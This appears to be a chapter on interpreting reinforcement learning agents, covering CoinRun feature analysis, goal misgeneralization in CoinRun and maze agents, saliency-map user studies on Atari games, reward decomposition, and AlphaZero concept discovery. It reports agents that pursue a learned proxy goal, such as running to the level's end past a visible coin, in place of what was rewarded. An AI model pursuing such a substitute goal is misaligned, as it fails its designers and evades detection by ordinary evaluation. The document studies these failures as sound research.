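Activating examples show only where a feature is active, just as a policy summary shows only the states someone selected. For example, the two-state summary of the invented driving agent from the beginning suggested that the agent brakes when something gets in its way. On those two states alone, this interpretation has a specificity and a sensitivity of 100%.

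Over all eight states, both figures are 75%. The car brakes in four states, but in one of them the crossing is empty, which is a false alarm for the interpretation. Something is in the car's way in four states, but in one of them, the pedestrian at night, the car keeps driving. That is a missed case, like the passage about nerve fibers.

Researchers with a simulator could adapt Tian and colleagues' method by creating scenes that resemble the clips and counting how often the car still brakes. If these scenes also showed pedestrians in daylight, the agent would look reliable, just as imitations of the examples for "starts with S" could leave out "short". Someone would have to change the lighting to find the fault.

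## A CoinRun agent examined through both its behavior and its features

Changing one detail of a scene can expose a fault that ordinary recordings never show. In 2021, researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, a video game in which agents learn to collect it. Another team had already published a study of one CoinRun agent's internal features, and the researchers tested that agent on the changed levels too, so there is evidence about the same network from both its behavior and its features.

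### The game and the agent

A CoinRun character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which the only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent trained on many levels can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

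In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton trained a convolutional network on about two billion steps of CoinRun. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. The shades of two small squares in the corner of the image show the character's speed.

The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each of nine actions, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. The critic estimates *V(s)*, the future reward expected from the current state. Since the coin is the only reward, this is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take. The critic helps correct the actor during training, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

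The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The team went through some of the failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped too far toward the buzzsaw.

### Features found in recorded play

Hilton's team first tried to synthesize images for the network's neurons, but beyond the first layer they got only featureless clouds of color. They varied the random shifts between steps, penalized extreme colors, and retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but none of this helped noticeably. They believe the game requires so little visual skill that the network can identify objects from a few telltale pixels. Such shortcuts work on pictures from the game but behave unpredictably on the arbitrary images searched during synthesis.

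Exemplars from recorded play worked better. The procedure was as follows:

1. Sample a few thousand pictures from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and run them through the network.
2. Take the activations of one layer, the third of five convolutional layers, and arrange them in a table *A* with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel.
3. Approximate the table as a product of two smaller tables, $A \approx WH$, with no negative numbers in either. Each row of *H* is a direction, a fixed mixture of channels, and *W* gives the strength of each direction at each position.
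4. For each direction, show the patches of the pictures where it is strongest, with a limit on how many can come from the same position.

Step 3, non-negative matrix factorization, found directions that were mostly close to single channels. The team labeled 16 of these directions by hand from their patches, using labels including "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "long left-facing wall" and "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

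The limit in step 4 is a diversity rule. A stricter version, which picked the strongest example separately for every position on the screen, showed that the coin direction also responded to a white speed square in the corner, which the ordinary patches had not revealed. A white square means that the character is running right at full speed. The left half of the display was nearly blank, because the character is always in the center of the picture and the coin was never behind it.

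To find out which features affect the value estimate, the team used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. If *a* is the layer's activations and *F* is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, then

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

The calculation gradually raises all the activations from zero to their actual values and credits each one with the change it causes in the value estimate. (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.) The credits add up to the value estimate minus what the network would output if the whole layer were zero. Coins usually got positive credit and enemies negative credit.

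The team warned that credit can be hard to divide between things that always occur together, such as coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, or nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall, with nearly the same result. Training on ordinary levels doesn't favor any of these solutions over the others.

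### Moments chosen by surprise

This agent has no Q-values, so state importance can't be computed directly. To find errors, Hilton's team instead looked for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. For a single step, the surprise is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This has the same form as the correction in Q-learning, with the critic's estimates in place of Q-values and γ set to 0.999. The score they used, generalized advantage estimation, also adds the surprises from later steps, each weighted about 95% as much as the one before.

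The search found two brief misperceptions. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, a surprise of about +0.03, because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall as if it were a coin. In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, a surprise of about −0.09, mostly because the network mistook the crouching gray-blue character for a buzzsaw. Neither lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

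Ranking states by surprise can reveal a kind of blind spot that ranking by importance misses. In the invented driving example, the agent's estimate for keeping its speed toward the pedestrian at night was 9. If the car hit the pedestrian and received −90, the surprise would be −99, and that state would go to the top of the list. But this requires that the recordings include the collision and that something register the penalty, so the method is more useful for reviewing past accidents than for predicting new ones.

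### Removing a feature from the network

A label such as "buzzsaw obstacle" implies that the agent will have trouble with buzzsaws if the feature is taken away. Hilton's team tested this by editing the weights. If *v* is the feature's direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that points along *v* and leaves the rest alone. With *v* = (1, 0), for example, it turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). They built this matrix into the next layer's weights, so the rest of the network could no longer receive the feature. Then they ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with. The figures are percentages of all levels:

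| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on the other kinds of collision. This supports a label much better than a page of similar patches does. The smaller rise for right-moving enemies in the third row doesn't necessarily mean that row's label is flawed, since enemies can change direction.

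The last row is a control that shows how much more often the agent fails when it can't see buzzsaws at all. The edit produced only 39% of that increase in failures. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50%, but the team couldn't go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, so the feature explains only part of how the agent avoids them.

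They did not edit the coin feature. The results would have been hard to interpret on ordinary levels anyway, because an agent that no longer detected coins could still succeed by running to the right.

### What the agent did when the coin moved

In June 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported in an online post that they had trained their own agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps, but unless they happened to bump into the coin, they ran past it to the end of the level. Hilton's published agent did the same.

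The group called this an objective robustness failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the later paper on the experiments, uses the now-standard term "goal misgeneralization", which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

The number of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent can collect many coins just by heading right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. They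 also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Saying that the agents ignored the coin may be slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often. The coin may have slightly affected where they went, though far less than the end of the level did.

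### Why the earlier evidence couldn't settle the goal

Anyone who had watched the original agent would have seen it reach the coin in about 199 levels out of 200. "It's trying to get the coin" is a natural conclusion, and so is "it's trying to get to the right-hand end". Langosco and colleagues give a formula that shows why watching more levels doesn't help:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

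Here η(*R*) is the probability the viewer assigns to goal *R* before seeing any rollouts, and *p(τ | R)* is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the rollout τ. On ordinary levels both goals lead to practically the same run, so *p(τ | R)* is about the same for both, and a viewer who starts at 50–50 will still be at 50–50 after a thousand such rollouts.

A single changed level can provide more evidence than all the unchanged ones. Suppose the agent runs past a coin it could easily have reached. If a coin-seeking agent would do that 2% of the time and a right-running agent 60% of the time (invented numbers), the probability that the agent is just running right rises from 50% to 0.60/0.62, or about 97%.

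*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" when the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behavior. Its agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the agents that failed at the intended goal still did well at the substitute, although no training run had rewarded it. Without the results on the substitute goal, incompetence in an unfamiliar level could have explained the failures.

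No selection rule can get around this, because the recordings of ordinary play contain no distinguishing levels. The exemplars have the same limitation. All the coin patches came from pictures in which the coin was near the end of the level, so they couldn't show whether the feature responds to coins anywhere or only to coins beside a wall. The yellow-brown shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall, which in hindsight is a small hint that the wall matters. Even a perfect coin detector wouldn't establish the agent's goal, because an agent can detect coins without pursuing them.

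Armstrong and colleagues put this idea to practical use in an algorithm called ACE. It used the first 50 steps of 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to derive two possible goals that both fit the training data. It could then show a person one typical picture of success for each goal, and the person would choose the right one. With that answer and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without an answer, the agent pursued the average of the two goals and collected the coin in 65.42%. Two pictures were enough because the algorithm had selected them to distinguish the goals. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily examine how it arrived at the right pair.

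### A second look at the coin feature

Koch and colleagues then used the published tools on levels with moved coins to see whether the features would have revealed the problem. Attribution had shown the coin contributing positively to the value estimate in ordinary levels, but it generally showed no positive contribution in the changed levels.

Koch and colleagues also repeated the factorization on recordings from the changed levels. The single coin feature was gone, and coins instead appeared among the top patches of several features, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws and sometimes with colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed to respond to coins in a way that depended on the surroundings.

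Hilton agreed in the comments that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the feature analysis. One was that his team had trained its agent on the original CoinRun, while Koch and colleagues had built their test levels from a later version, made for the Procgen benchmark, that lacks the gray speed squares. The test images therefore differed from what the network had seen in training by more than the position of the coin. Since the coin feature also responded to one of those squares, the change of version alone could plausibly have changed the feature's behavior.

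He also pointed out that they had used the changed levels both to choose the features and to measure their credit. The old coin direction might still have affected the value estimate, but too little to be chosen. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on changed ones would have shown whether it did. If its credit did fall, it would still be unclear whether the feature was less active on moved coins or the later layers had stopped using it.

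His last point, about exemplars in general, was that a feature that puts only a small weight on coins can still have coins in most of its top examples. He thought something similar had happened in his own study with the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature. All of its top patches contained a buzzsaw, but in recordings of play it was often active on platforms with no buzzsaw visible.

In a hypothetical example, a feature's activation is 1.0 for a platform edge, plus 0.3 if there is also a buzzsaw. The pool has 1,000 patches with a platform edge, and 50 of those also have a buzzsaw.

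| Patch | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform edge and buzzsaw | 50 | 1.3 |
| Platform edge only | 950 | 1.0 |

All of the top 50 patches contain a buzzsaw. A reader who called it a buzzsaw feature would find a specificity of 100% in the exemplars and 5% in the pool. A minor contribution can decide the ranking when the major one is the same for every patch near the top, so the illusion can occur even if the feature doesn't have two unrelated meanings and the pool isn't missing anything.

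So the repeated analysis is weak evidence about how many coin detectors the network has. Neither the several features with coins among their top patches nor the one clean coin feature in the original study establishes the number.

### Measuring the value estimate directly

Koch and colleagues got a clearer result by plotting the agent's value estimate over one run in which the coin had been moved. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall.

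One run is weak evidence, but Langosco and colleagues followed it up with 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. This let them vary the coin and the position separately, which they couldn't do with the original recordings. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

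They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent kept going right and passed through it. The actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "get to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

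This seriously limits the feature study, because the attributions linking coins to higher value explained the critic's output, and the actor chooses the moves. Even a perfect explanation of the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior at the permeable wall.

It also limits what ranking by surprise can reveal. When the agent is stuck jumping against a solid wall, the network receives nearly the same image at each step and, because it has no memory, should produce nearly the same estimate. With no reward and a constant estimate *V*, the surprise at each step is only −0.001*V*. The jumping is the most obvious symptom of the wrong goal, but it might never reach the top of the list.

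### Variety in the training levels

Hilton's team had a theory about when features are interpretable at all, which they call the diversity hypothesis. They propose that interpretable features tend to form for those aspects of a game that vary enough during training. To test it, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number, and two researchers rated how many of each agent's features made sense. These are averages over the agents and raters:

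| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The team considers the hypothesis highly unproven.

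Even across 100,000 levels, only the layout varied, and the coin was always at the end. The agent could therefore complete 99% of new levels and have mostly interpretable features without needing to learn that the coin was the goal.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Another group replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

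If the coin is moved in 2% of 100,000 training levels, the agent has 2,000 levels from which to learn that running right isn't always enough. But a person watching five clips drawn at random from such a pool would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a moved coin.

### Mazes and other games

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. This habit was more persistent than the one in CoinRun, because the agent still relied on location even after training with the cheese spread over a fairly large region around the corner.

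In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these agents in much more detail. Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, so each maze could distinguish going for the cheese from going for the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. For paths of equal length, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

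The description "it wants the corner" is therefore also wrong for this agent. At that rate, about one in five summaries made of five random clips from these mazes would show the agent reaching the cheese in every clip, giving a viewer no sign of a problem.

Mini and colleagues visually inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that marked the position of the cheese. To test the label, they replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

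Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent toward a location the researchers chose. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. As with the buzzsaws, the edits confirmed the label but showed that it was incomplete.

It is unclear whether these channels are part of a drive toward cheese or just record its location, which later layers may or may not use. The edits fit both readings. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the network nearer to its output and describes a channel whose total activation was above 35 in the mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and mostly below 7 in the other examples. That activation is closer to a choice of direction, though it still isn't a goal.

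Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found the same kind of mistake when they sorted an agent's states into eight groups by its internal activations. In Ninja, a similar game with a mushroom at the right-hand end, one group contained the agent's final approach. The agent entered this group when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one episode it reached the wall, had no mushroom in view, and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. Fifteen people who watched clips sorted this way from Ninja and two other games generally agreed that each group showed one consistent skill, but what triggered the final approach became clear only from the unusual episode without a mushroom.

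More recent work tries to predict an agent's goal from its training setup, before anyone looks at clips or features. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments that differ from the training environments. Its model of how training shapes behavior fits the results well. Testing in that many changed environments at least lets the researchers observe what each agent does when the possible goals conflict.

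## Agents shown with and without saliency maps

Langosco and colleagues separated two explanations of the CoinRun agent's behavior by changing the game. A saliency map may help when people have only the network and recordings of ordinary play. It marks the parts of a frame that most affect the network's output, so someone watching a clip sees what the agent did and which parts of the screen its choice depended on. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps, and most of the experiments use Atari games.

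### Two Breakout agents that play alike

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make saliency maps for games like this by blurring a small patch of the frame, running the network again, and measuring how much its output changes:

$$S(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

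Here *I* is the frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the same frame blurred around pixel (*i*, *j*), and π gives the network's raw score for each action. If blurring the ball changes the scores from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 1), the saliency there is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. The method repeats this for patches five pixels apart and colors the frame by saliency.

A saliency map attributes an output to parts of the input but doesn't identify features inside the network. If the map is bright over the ball, blurring the ball changes the action scores, but the network might represent the ball's position, its speed, or only a light pixel in that spot. Hilton's team could refer to a coin feature in CoinRun because they had attributed the output to activations inside the network.

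Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They made a few pixels at the top of each frame encode the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. One agent learned to imitate the expert with these hints. A control agent learned the same way, but its hint pixels had random values. Both reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

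They then showed videos of the two agents to 31 students, who answered multiple-choice questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps, and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with real hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. After the plain video, 67.7% said the agent with real hints used the ball, and after the video with maps, the same share said it used the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the maps showed that it also responded to the paddle and the bricks.

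Everyone saw the plain video first, so some of the improvement could come from watching twice. A second viewing is unlikely to explain why so many people switched to the hint pixels in particular, although the answer options may have drawn attention to those pixels. Even with the maps, eight of the 31 students thought the agent that relied on hints was more robust.

The planted cue was also unusually easy to spot, since it was in every frame and had no other role in the game. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues such as a text tag or a blurred background in the training pictures of image classifiers. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When people didn't know what cue to look for, neither saliency maps nor two other kinds of explanation helped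 them detect the classifier's reliance on a planted cue. The maps were still not effective when people were told about the possible cues in advance. In separate tests, the maps sometimes highlighted a cue that the classifier did not use.

### Pac-Man clips with and without maps

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) measured what saliency maps add to a policy summary. They trained three agents on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The first was rewarded according to the ordinary game score, the second only for eating power pellets, and the third according to the ordinary score with a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

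Each of 133 people saw one of four kinds of summary. The five clips in a summary were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and were shown with or without saliency maps drawn in green over the picture.

The researchers made these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the Q-value of the chosen action. Each neuron passes its share of that value, called its relevance *R*, to the neurons that fed into it:

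$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z^+_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here $z^+_{jk}$ is what neuron *j* contributed to neuron *k*, with negative contributions counted as zero. If neuron *k* has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −3, the inputs receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. Huber and colleagues used a more selective rule between the convolutional layers to keep the maps uncluttered. In this example, that rule would give all 10 to the input that contributed 6.

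Participants first watched a summary of each agent, selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, and described the strategy in writing. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player each time.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Important clips | Important clips with maps |
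|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

People who saw important clips scored much higher on objects than people who saw other clips, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They were also better at choosing the better agent, but this difference was significant only without maps (p = 0.014).

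Adding maps did not significantly improve any of the results. The results closest to significance were the choice of agent from random clips, which rose from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), and the written descriptions of strategy from important clips, whose average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). The descriptions improved mainly because more people wrote that the agent relied on the area right around Pac-Man. The important clips helped people identify the agents' goals, such as eating power pellets, but the maps did not.

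Even the improvement in the descriptions may be partly due to how they were scored. The answer key, which two of the researchers wrote in advance, counted "focus on Pac-Man" as correct for all three agents. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how an agent actually reasons. Some participants may therefore have scored higher only because they could see which areas the saliency maps highlighted in green.

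With random clips, the score for objects was lower when people saw saliency maps than when they didn't. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. This is weak evidence, because they hadn't predicted the result and it is one of many comparisons. But it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless when the clips are uninformative.

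Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their written justifications in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and fewer still in the second. Some participants found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its map covered many areas, when the agent hadn't learned which areas mattered. The maps also barely depended on which action they were supposed to explain.

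Participants with more AI experience may have benefited from the saliency maps. Among them, those who saw important clips with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the clips alone. But these groups had only four and five people.

### When the clips already separate the agents

The two studies used saliency maps for different purposes. The Breakout agents behaved almost identically in the recordings, so no selection of clips could have shown a viewer which one relied on the hints. That information had to come from the network, and a saliency map provides it by measuring how the network responds to blurred frames that never occurred in play.

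The three Pac-Man agents behaved differently. A viewer who sees Pac-Man eat a power pellet and then ignore the blue ghosts has good evidence about that agent's goal, and a saliency map adds little. The maps mostly marked the area around Pac-Man for all three agents, so they did little to distinguish them, just as ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't distinguish the two possible goals.

The studies also used different games, viewers and kinds of map, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. A better test would show the same people two pairs of agents, one in which the agents differ visibly from each other and one in which they don't, with the same kind of map for both.

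### Splitting the expected reward by source

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bar charts of what the agent expects to gain. This requires training the agent with a separate Q-value for each source of reward *c*. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

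$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In the driving game, an agent earns reward for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the rightmost lane. Suppose two agents move right, each with a total expected reward of 9 (the numbers are invented). For one agent, 7 of the 9 comes from being in the rightmost lane, while for the other, 7 comes from the lane change itself. A clip would look the same for both agents, but the bars showing where the expected reward comes from would differ.

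As in the study by Huber and colleagues, the clips were selected at random or by HIGHLIGHTS and shown with or without the extra explanation. After screening, the driving game study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. Participants judged which of two reward sources an agent gave more weight to, or whether it weighted them equally.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games (p < 0.001 in Pac-Man), whichever way the clips were chosen. Without the bars, showing important clips helped in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the driving game. With the bars, choosing important moments made no significant difference overall.

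Combining bars with important moments may have helped people judge agents whose preferences were close. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars at important moments judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars at random moments, 26% for important clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. In Pac-Man, a similarly close preference for ghosts over ordinary pellets was much harder to judge. The best group was right 31% of the time, no better than picking one of the three answers at random.

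The bars had an advantage partly because they show the expected amount of each reward, and Septon and colleagues asked about the agent's priorities among several rewards. They acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. They also displayed the bars with still images, while the groups without bars watched videos, so the format could account for some of the difference. People's accuracy rose, but their confidence and satisfaction did not.

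Reward decomposition also can't reveal a goal that isn't among the rewards. A chart for the CoinRun agent would have a single bar labeled "coin", even though the agent ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

### Testing what a map seems to show

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps of agents and found 46 claims based on the maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

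Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim precisely enough to predict what will happen to the saliency map when the game changes, then changing the game to test the prediction. They did this for three claims, using versions of Breakout and the maze game Amidar in which they could move any object.

Strong Breakout agents often open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can bounce above them. Saliency maps can be bright over the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright region should move when the tunnel does. But when researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's location, so it is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels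 in general. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, since the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse by varying amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do the most damage.

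The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player, which is how it looked to the researchers when they watched the game. As with BERT's random sentences, the pattern people saw wasn't there. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and salience, and moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't establish them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers have used the maps mainly for exploration, and tries to turn them into a more systematic measurement.

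Later work on Pong showed that a saliency map can be accurate and still mislead. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps of Pong agents marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when they made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is above 99%, and the agents had learned to use the paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

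The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. A viewer would naturally assume that the agent was watching its opponent in order to beat it, and the maps would look the same if that were true.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made similar changes to many Atari games, mostly ones that should make them easier. For example, they made the cars in a road-crossing game stand still. Every type of agent they tested did worse overall on the changed games, while people generally coped well. They argue that changing the game is the only way to demonstrate explicitly that an agent relies on a shortcut. Other evidence can still suggest which change to try. Delfosse and colleagues thought to hide the opponent because they had also built a Pong agent with a readable decision tree, whose rules compared the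 heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

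## Agent states chosen by internal features: AlphaZero chess positions and robot rollouts

A saliency map adds information from inside the network to clips that someone has already chosen. Researchers can also use the network's activations to choose moments when one internal feature is strongly active. Hilton's team did this with patches of the CoinRun screen, and later studies have used whole chess positions, moves in a puzzle game, and recordings of robot arms.

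### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network estimates which side is winning and which moves are promising, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts are predictable from the trained network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They found each candidate as follows:

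1. Go through AlphaZero's games and keep positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. (The DISAGREEMENTS summaries of Frogger agents also started from states where two agents differ.)
2. From one such position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and a line that the search rated as clearly worse.
3. Run every position in both lines through the network and record the activations of one layer.
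4. Find a direction along which the preferred line scores higher at every step.

Step 4 is an optimization problem:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *v* is the concept's direction, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and the worse line. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, sets most of them to zero. (A vector of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version also has to demand some minimum gap.)

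Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (2, 1) then (3, 1) along the preferred line and (1, 1) then (1, 2) along the worse one. The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions because 2 ≥ 1 and 3 ≥ 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step because 1 < 2. If the preferred line seems chosen to avoid something rather than pursue it, the researchers reverse the inequality.

One of the layers they used has 16,384 neurons, so many directions can satisfy the conditions from a single position. To narrow the choice, they added worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line. Many candidate directions still fit only the position they came from.

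A prototype is another position that meets the same conditions. The researchers run the search from that position, take a line AlphaZero preferred and a worse one it rejected, and check that the preferred line scores higher along *v* at every step. Most dataset exemplars need an extreme activation, but a prototype only needs this difference between the two lines.

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen to c1 instead, to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

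### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The BERT study showed that a direction can produce convincing examples without being a meaningful unit. Schut and colleagues therefore required each concept to be teachable to another network. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

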